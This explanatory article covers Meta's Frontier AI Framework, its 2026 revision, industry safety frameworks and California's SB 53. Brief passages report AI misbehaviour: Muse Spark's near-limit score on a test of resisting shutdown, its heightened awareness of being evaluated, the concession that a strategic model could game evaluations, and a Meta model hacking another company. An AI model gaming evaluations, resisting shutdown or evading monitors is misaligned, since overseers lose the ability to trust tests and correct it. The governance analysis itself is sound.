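# "Frontier AI framework": Meta's safety document and the legal term in California's SB 53

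## Two uses of one phrase, and the company documents behind both

A frontier AI framework is an AI company's written plan for testing its most capable models for catastrophic dangers and responding to any it finds. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used the phrase as the title of a document, the *Frontier AI Framework*, which it published on 3 February 2025 to explain when it would withhold a dangerous model. The phrase is also a legal term in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write such a plan, publish it and comply with it.

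Meta dropped the title on 8 April 2026, when it published a new version called *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a Meta post from the same day, describes this version as broader and more rigorous than the original. The legal term remains in force. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier AI framework by its content and prescribes no title, so companies can choose their own, and most call theirs something else. The plainest general name is "safety framework", which leading AI companies used in the promise they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

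### What a safety framework contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under that definition, a model stops counting as a frontier model as better ones appear. SB 53 instead uses a fixed threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

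Training produces a set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", which determine how it responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a paid connection, or it can publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Publishing the weights is called an open-weight release. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post that introduced Meta's framework, argued strongly for such releases. Muse Spark, the model Meta launched alongside the renamed version of the framework, is closed, a change of strategy that Bloomberg Government reported in *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). After an open-weight release, the developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or stop people from removing the filters, so it has to finish any planned testing before the release.

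Safety frameworks share an "if-then" logic. A company names in advance a capability that could enable extreme harm, tests its models for it, and commits to a response if a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum described this logic in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

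In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Forum found that its members' documents use slight variations on one threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses it if, compared with the other resources available, it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. This extra help is usually called uplift. Developers test for it with question sets, with biosafety experts who try to get dangerous assistance from the model, and with studies of how far novices get when they can consult the model. If the uplift is significant, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and protecting its weights from theft. If it judges that these have reduced the risk enough, it can release the model. Otherwise, it holds the model back or stops developing it.

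Much depends on how a developer interprets "significantly" and "compared with". The Forum conceded that nobody has settled what counts as significant, which leaves each developer to use its own judgment. Developers also chose different baselines. In May 2025 Anthropic was comparing attackers who had its model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023, OpenAI was using the tools of 2021, and Amazon was using whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. A moving baseline can let the danger grow even when every model passes. Suppose that every few months some company releases a model slightly more useful to a weapon-maker than the last one. Each passes because it adds little to what is already available, but the increases add up. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it, but may hold back a careful company while its rivals release regardless.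 The Forum left the choice open.

Most companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. Meta instead started with catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them, and asked how far its model would enable those scenarios. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treated this as an emerging alternative and discussed two others. One is limits on computing power, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The other is numerical limits on risk, like the permitted chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour in aviation. These would be the most direct measure, but developers lack the historical data to estimate such numbers reliably for AI.

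### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul promise

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most detailed comparison of these documents, METR traces the idea to its own work in 2023. METR is a research organization that studies how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such document, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to raise its protections to the matching standard. In the version current in 2025, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

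Other companies adopted Anthropic's pairing of a danger level with a response, though in different terms. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists the next three policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, and the *AGI Readiness Policy* of Magic, a developer of coding models, in July 2024. OpenAI's first version graded risks from low to critical. The company could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if the score was high or below. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic has kept rewriting its own policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them from 2026.

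On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned the practice of three companies into a common promise. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each would also publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

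All of this was voluntary, and the text let companies change their approach later as long as they publicly explained why. Four more signatories (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) brought the total to twenty.

Meta published its framework a week before the deadline. According to the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements*, twelve of the twenty companies had published a document by then, though xAI's was still a draft. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen.

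Publishing a document was not enough to fulfill the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen companies after the deadline and concluded that ten of them, including Meta, had not fulfilled all of its components. Its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks the results down into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. The grades are one group's opinion of the documents, but the fact that some companies published none is harder to dispute.

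METR's December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies as its March edition, so companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, names six signatories that have published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken the promise.

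### Twelve titles for one kind of document

The Seoul text called for "a safety framework" but did not specify a title. The table lists nine of the twelve resulting documents, with the risks each covers and the kinds of halt it provides for, as METR recorded them in December 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Title | Risks covered | Conditions for halting |
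|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | CBRN, automated AI research, cyber operations | Deployment and development |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Deployment and development |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment | Deployment and development |
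| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | Deployment and development |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological, offensive cybersecurity | Deployment and development |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberoffense, AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons | Development |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control, misuse | Deployment |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyber, CBRN, persuasion, unlawful discrimination at scale | Development |
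| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code | None |

The other three are Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

The titles are a poor guide to what these documents contain. Anthropic's "policy" and OpenAI's "framework" are the same sort of document, while Cohere's and Google DeepMind's have little in common, though both are titled "frontier" frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework", "frontier AI framework" and several other terms as names for the same thing.

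The documents differ in substance, but the differences don't follow their names. Cohere and Nvidia address risks specific to particular uses as well as, or instead of, catastrophes, and Cohere focuses mainly on its business customers. xAI and Magic rely much more than the rest on numerical benchmark scores. METR also checked the twelve documents for nine common elements. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities.

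So the companies agree most on the promises that require the least of them. By METR's count, three of the twelve (Cohere, Naver and Nvidia) have no capability thresholds, which is a little surprising because thresholds of some kind were central to what the companies promised in Seoul. The Seoul text did allow other kinds, such as estimates of risk, so having no capability thresholds is not automatically a breach.

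METR's tally is lenient because it records only whether an element is present. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, used a stricter test. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The strict standard doesn't fully explain these low scores, since a company that adopted the best practice already present among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Still, the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage, and it is debatable whether a field this young should be held to the standards of nuclear power.

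### "Frontier AI framework" as a general name

During 2025, the title of Meta's document also became one of the general names for documents of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's papers show the shift. On 7 February, four days after Meta published its document, the Forum used the phrase "frontier AI safety frameworks". In April, it used both that phrase and the shorter "frontier AI frameworks" when it introduced a series of reports on the subject, and it used both again in its biosafety paper of 12 May. By 18 June, the short form was in the title of a report, in which the Forum listed six members' documents as frontier AI frameworks, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*.

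Meta's title is a little older than these papers, and Meta belongs to the Forum, so the title could have influenced their wording. But the short form could just as easily have come from people tiring of the long one.

California's legislators also used the phrase in the general sense. In the findings that open SB 53, they said that creating, using and publishing "frontier AI frameworks" was already an industry best practice, which the major developers had established voluntarily. The same sentence adds that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, which was the legislators' reason for going beyond voluntary practice. The findings name no company, and the plural fits the dozen documents that then existed better than it fits Meta's alone, so there is no good reason to think that the law took its term from Meta.

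## Meta's Frontier AI Framework: its release rules, its critics and its 2026 revision

Meta started its 2025 Framework with a list of catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backward from them. It reasoned that a model's abilities change quickly and have both good and bad uses, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same (Meta, 2025).

### From a list of disasters to a release decision

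Meta listed an outcome only if it met four criteria. It had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path. It had to be catastrophic. It had to be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not bring it about at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. Its harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Six outcomes met all four criteria. Three concern cybersecurity: a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, automated discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws before defenders can fix them, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons: the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the spread of known high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of biological weapons with new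 capabilities.

For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios. In the fraud scenario, a model runs a whole scam, from grooming the victim to moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market. Meta also gave examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need, which for fraud were long-term planning and the use of websites and tools. It kept the full details private because they could help an attacker.

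Before training a model, staff picked a "reference class" of comparable models to predict how the new one would perform. They tested an early version for the enabling capabilities. If it lacked any of them, training continued. If it had them all, staff tested whether it could carry out the scenario with the extra tools a real attacker might add. After applying safeguards, they assessed the remaining danger, or "residual risk". A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more testing or demanded more safeguards.

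The result depended on which of three thresholds the model had reached:

- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and no safeguard could prevent this in the planned deployment. Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.
- High: the model would give significant uplift toward a scenario without enabling anyone to complete it. Meta would not release it, and would limit access to a core research team while it tried to reduce the risk to moderate.
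- Moderate: the model would give no significant uplift. Meta could release it.

Meta could also reclassify a critical model as high without changing the model. Each threat scenario covered an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, but other parts might still be out of reach. For example, a model might be able to guide a small group through the laboratory work for a weapon, but the group might still have no way to use the weapon effectively. Meta would pause development and look for such remaining barriers. If it found one, it would add a new threat scenario to the document and run its assessments again, and the model could then count as high. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate safeguards.

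The logic is reasonable, because help with one of two necessary steps isn't enough to cause a disaster. But the route let Meta rewrite its rule after a model had failed it, and nobody outside the company had to agree. The potential damage was limited, because Meta could resume development but still couldn't release a model rated high risk.

### Four points of uplift, or thirty-four

The line between high and moderate risk depended on "significant uplift", and the amount of uplift depends on what the model is compared with. In a hypothetical example, 10% of people attempting a dangerous task succeed with the internet alone, 40% with the internet and existing AI models, and 44% with the new model. The new model's uplift is then 34 percentage points over the internet alone, but 4 over existing models.

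Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Under that definition, the uplift would be 4 points, which hardly sounds significant.

There is a good argument for counting this way, because if Meta withheld the model, 40% of attackers would still succeed using existing ones, so withholding it would prevent little harm. The argument gets weaker with repeated releases. After ten releases that each add 4 points, 80% of attackers succeed, although every model passed. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this "risk creep", and Meta's own earlier models would be part of the baseline. The comparison can also hide a loss of control. If the existing models are closed, their developers can still block a user or fix a weakness, which nobody can do if the new model has open weights.

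Small differences are hard to detect, too. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a study needs a couple of dozen people per group to distinguish 44% from 10%, but about 2,400 per group to distinguish 44% from 40%. A study of realistic size would therefore probably find no significant uplift even if there was some.

### The charge of permissiveness

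The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, responded the week the document came out. It welcomed Meta's acknowledgment that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling it a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open-source AI. It also commended Meta for keeping the promise it had made in Seoul, but thought Meta had drawn its thresholds too narrowly.

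Its main complaint was about the word "uniquely", which left unclear whether Meta's model would still count as unique if another company's model or a few human experts could also enable the scenario. Meta answered this in an appendix, though not reassuringly, by calling a model critical if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two rival companies had equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical.

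The best reply is that a model didn't have to be unique to count as high, and Meta would not release a high model. But this doesn't cover every case, because the high category was for models that give significant uplift without enabling any scenario. A model that enables one, though not uniquely, fits neither the high nor the critical definition. If the control group already has an equally capable rival model, the new one would show almost no uplift and could be rated moderate.

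The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have "all" the enabling capabilities, so one that helped with a single important step could escape restriction. The Center partly misread the framework. Having all the capabilities triggered tests for critical risk, and a model that lacked some could still be rated high risk if it helped with key tasks. But a model that lacked even one might never have reached the more thorough tests.

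The high and critical thresholds are also hard to tell apart because several scenarios include a cost. A skilled team with enough money can already break into a company. The scenario is doing it automatically, for much less money or in much less time. A model that makes the attack cheap enough has therefore enabled the scenario, even if it only improved on something people could already do. Meta could fairly reply that helping with parts of an attack is still different from completing one, but the document gave no price at which one becomes the other. Both thresholds blocked release, so the ambiguity mattered more for whether development had to stop.

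It gave no other numerical thresholds either. Meta explained in footnotes that the science of evaluation could not yet support definitive numbers, and left the judgment to experts and senior managers. Without a number, an outsider could not check whether Meta had applied its rule correctly or consistently, although an arbitrary number could give false confidence.

Meta's original framework did not cover loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. The Center for AI Policy found this strange when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend. Meta held that it should concentrate on urgent risks it could simulate instead of spreading its efforts across theoretical ones. This was defensible in early 2025, but Meta abandoned the approach 14 months later.

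Most of the safeguards Meta gave as examples have limits when a model's weights are released. The examples were fine-tuning, filters against misuse, sanctions screening, "geogating" (blocking users by location) and staged release. Filters and location blocks don't bind someone who has downloaded the weights. The effects of fine-tuning stay with the model, but further fine-tuning can undo them. Staged release only gives defenders time to prepare. The framework did require tests to reflect the planned form of release, which implies that tests of an open model should not count a filter any user could skip, but Meta never said so plainly.

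### The case for openness

Meta's view that openness is itself a safety measure helps explain its tolerance for risk. In the 2025 Framework, Meta argued that publishing weights lets outside experts examine a model and improve everyone's understanding of the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued more broadly that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check, as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejected the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe.

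This argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix software flaws, and more computing power helps them. A biological attacker may need to succeed only once, and extra computing power doesn't let defenders produce a vaccine quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg himself had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI capabilities might make open release unsafe.

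Meta also wanted to weigh benefits against risks, at least for models below the critical threshold. It correctly noted that benefits such as faster research are as hard to quantify as risks, and that ignoring them could lead a company to choose safeguards that make a model useless. But Meta didn't explain how to weigh the two. Under its own table, a model rated high risk should not have been released, however useful it was.

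### What changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (the 2026 Framework) ends with a log of its main changes. The table compares the two versions.

| | 2025 Framework | 2026 Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Test for critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, beyond the reach of safeguards | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one beyond the reach of safeguards |
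| Response to critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Test for high | Significant uplift toward a scenario, without enabling it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Response to high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Response to moderate | Release | Deploy |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
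| Who decides | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Public reporting | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

To "substantially contribute", a model only has to be "a material factor" in the outcome. This test is much easier to meet than "uniquely enable", so more models should trigger safeguards. It also covers models that enable a scenario when others could too, which the earlier test left out. The table of measures no longer includes the route by which a model rated critical could be re-rated high after Meta updated the document.

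One of the most important changes is not in the log. An outcome now counts as "net new" only if it is impossible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta also rewrote the cybersecurity scenarios to compare costs with a world that lacks frontier AI. In the invented example, the uplift against this baseline would be 34 points. But the document now contains two baselines, because Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study. The control group in that definition still has existing AI models, which would make the uplift 4 points.

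For high models, the new response differs from the old one mostly in its label, though it sounds much weaker. In 2025 Meta already planned to reduce a high model's risk to moderate, after which it could presumably release the model. The response to critical models is looser. Meta had promised to pause development while it investigated, but the new table lets development proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and doesn't define acceptable. The text below the table is stricter and requires safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower, so a company in a hurry could follow the table instead. The access rules are also vaguer, with "heightened access controls" replacing the limit to a small number of experts.

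The new version is stricter about open weights. Meta now assumes that an attacker with the weights can retrain the model, and it promises to train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. This answers the objection about filters and geogating, at least in writing. The new version also names two responsible officers, which makes it easier to know whom to blame, but both work for Meta and one of them, the Chief AI Officer, supervises the other.

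Meta also added numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model stays at moderate if it scores below 75% on every category of simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Allowing ten attempts makes the test sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts provisionally as high until it has been given harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alert.

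Meta sets less demanding thresholds for safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could support the development of biological weapons, it requires safe responses to at least 80%, or 40% when testers use typical techniques for defeating safeguards. For loss of control, Meta requires a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which tests for behavior such as resisting shutdown. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may revise them.

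Overall, Meta tightened the conditions that send a model for safeguards and loosened what happens to the most dangerous ones during development.

### The models Meta released

Meta's main release under the 2025 Framework was Llama 4, which came out with open weights in April 2025. It may not have counted as a frontier model. In one place Meta applied the framework to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and in another only to those that exceed them, while Fortune (2026) wrote that Llama 4 was "widely panned as a dud". It is harder for a model to fall outside the 2026 definition, which includes any model trained with at least 10^26 operations and any likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models.

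Muse Spark, a closed model launched on 8 April 2026, was the first model under the new rules. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted Zuckerberg's promise that open models would follow.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that a public release would materially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. It then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring, and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. The deployed system gave safe responses to 98% of BioTIER requests.

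The high rating suggests that the 2026 revision made a difference. Muse Spark scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on most of the chemistry and biology tests. Benchmark scores are no substitute for an uplift study, but a comparison with existing models might well have shown little uplift and allowed the model's release with a moderate rating.

Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower even without safeguards. The model solved 65.4% of the Cybench hacking challenges on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Meta gave loss of control the same rating because the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal alongside its assigned task.

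Its score on Agentic Misalignment was closer to the limit, at 47.7% against a maximum of 50%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have narrowly failed with 51.4%. Meta dated the framework one day before the launch, so it may have chosen the limit already knowing the score. It could also have considered the range of scores among leading models. Public information doesn't show how it chose the limit.

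The tests may also not have captured the model's normal behavior. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being evaluated than any other model it had seen. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta conceded that a sufficiently strategic model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone could not rule this out.

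Meta followed the same process for two more closed releases. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* keeps the same risk ratings for a version that coordinates several agents. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July with a separate evaluation report, and Fortune (2026) reported that developers could use it through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Meta also promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, and gave its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them (Axios, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). The announcement came days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay,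 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October with 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training because its weights are open, and that it passed under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta seems to have renamed the document again, so the thresholds applied to the model may differ from April's. Muse Spark's original rating had relied partly on monitoring users, which Meta can't do when people run the model on their own computers, so the evidence for the open version is especially important. Meta published detailed results in a model card on the day of the release, but listed the full evaluation report as "available soon".

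## The legal term in SB 53 and its counterparts in other laws

SB 53 (California, 2025) defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Its meaning depends mostly on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines separately and quite narrowly.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The law covers foreseeable and material risks that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. More than 50 people have to die or suffer serious injury, or property damage has to exceed $1 billion, and the harm has to come from a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. In that incident, the model also has to do at least one of the following:

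- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of these kinds of incident. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy nonprofit, lists them together as if any one were enough.

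The condition about human oversight makes the law narrower on hacking than on weapons. The first item applies if a model gives a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent, but the second doesn't apply if a criminal directs a model through each step of a cyberattack, however great the damage. Meta's hacking and fraud scenarios have no such limit. The "single incident" condition could also exclude a lot of fraud. A scam that takes $10,000 from each of 200,000 people does $2 billion of damage, but a company could argue that this is 200,000 incidents.

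The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm caused by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, and information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model".

That qualification matters because of the dispute over baselines. The law excludes the risk when a model repeats instructions from a library book, but not when the only other source of the instructions is a rival company's chatbot. So a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that other models give the same ones. Meta's definition of an uplift study gives the control group existing AI models, so such a study could miss help that counts under the law.

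### Who has to write a framework

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that trains a foundation model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has made a frontier model.

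A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. But it needs a framework only if it is a large frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about each model they release.

Because a fixed threshold will go out of date, California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

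The figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine only which disasters a framework has to address. SB 53 sets no threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. It doesn't forbid any capability, set a maximum probability of disaster or require every developer to use a particular safeguard. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and a company could still comply if it set them very high. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "a very light-touch approach".

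### Meta's text against the ten required matters

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which now contains the main duties, lists ten matters that a framework must describe. The table shows how far Meta's 2025 Framework, a voluntary document written before the law existed, already met these requirements, and what Meta added in 2026.

| Required matter | Meta's 2025 Framework | What the 2026 Framework adds |
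|---|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Follows the Seoul commitments but names no technical standard | General references to standards and best practices |
| 2. Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Clear: three levels, without numbers | Some illustrative numbers |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on the assessments | Clear: a response for each level, with examples | Tests of whether safeguards work |
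| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Clear for release, vague for internal use | A definition of deployment that includes internal deployment |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Thin: outside experts "where appropriate" | Reports on the access given to outside evaluators |
| 6. Updating the framework and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures | An expectation of updates, with no schedule | A yearly review and criteria for new reports |
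| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | Thin: restricted access and unspecified protections | A baseline of controls against insiders and outsiders, not itemized |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Almost nothing: "response protocols" in a list of mitigations | A short description of an incident response program |
| 9. Governing the process internally | Clear process, but an unnamed leadership team | Named officers and a channel for reporting violations |
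| 10. Managing risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Almost nothing: passing mentions of internal deployment | Regular assessments, summaries for authorities and tests for evading monitors |

The 2025 text explained well how Meta would decide whether to release a model, which was what Meta had designed it to do. It explained poorly what could go wrong before or after a release. That is a serious gap, because a model can escape its developer's control or help someone steal its weights while only employees are using it.

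The text also left out radiological and nuclear weapons and loss of control, all of which the legal definition includes. Meta has since added loss of control but still treats radiological and nuclear risk as a subject for research, arguing that the materials are harder to get than expert information. That may well be right, and a company is free to conclude that a risk is low. But the conclusion is easier to accept after an assessment, and Meta had not yet decided whether or how to test for radiological and nuclear risk.

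A thin description may be enough, because the statute says only that a framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each matter. On a literal reading, a sentence about consulting outside experts where appropriate describes an approach, even if the company never finds it appropriate. The best argument against this reading is the law's stated purpose. The legislature wanted "standardized, and objective reporting" and included an instruction to construe the law liberally, so a court could decide that a description has to give the public some information.

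The literal reading still seems more likely to prevail when a framework describes a matter only briefly, because the legislature could have required minimum standards and didn't. Leaving a matter out is harder to defend, since the framework has to describe "all" ten. On that view, the 2025 Framework would probably have failed on incidents and internal use, while the 2026 Framework includes at least something on every matter.

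Some of the new wording suggests that Meta revised the document with SB 53 in mind. The document's definition of frontier AI now includes a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", the same units the statute uses. A passage on physical machinery refers to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is the statute's exact phrase. The new reporting channel covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in SB 53's whistleblower protections.

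### The duties attached to the document

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with," and conspicuously publish its framework. The duty to comply is the most important because it makes the company's own promises enforceable, but it is hard to apply to documents full of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

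The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

It also has to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to summarize the company's risk assessments under its framework, their results, how far third parties were involved, and what else the company did to follow the framework. A model card can serve as the report if it contains these summaries, so Meta could have met the requirement for Muse Spark Open with the card it published on release day, even though the full evaluation report came later.

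Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so state employees can learn about a dangerous model before its release but the public can't.

The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

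The penalty for breaking these rules depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The same limit applies to failing to report a critical safety incident. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for Meta it is a much smaller share. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that ignores its own rule for a month could have committed one violation or thirty.

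### Meta's missing justification

It is unclear whether Meta met these duties between 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and 8 April, when Meta published its revised framework. Meta's change log lists no version between the original of February 2025 and the revision dated 7 April 2026.

The 2025 Framework is therefore the most likely to have been Meta's legal framework in those months, despite its gaps. But Meta could have used a separate compliance document, as Anthropic did when it published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 and other laws and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. The start date of Meta's duty is also uncertain, because it depends on when Meta began training a model above the computing threshold. Muse Spark was due in April, so Meta had probably started by January or soon after.

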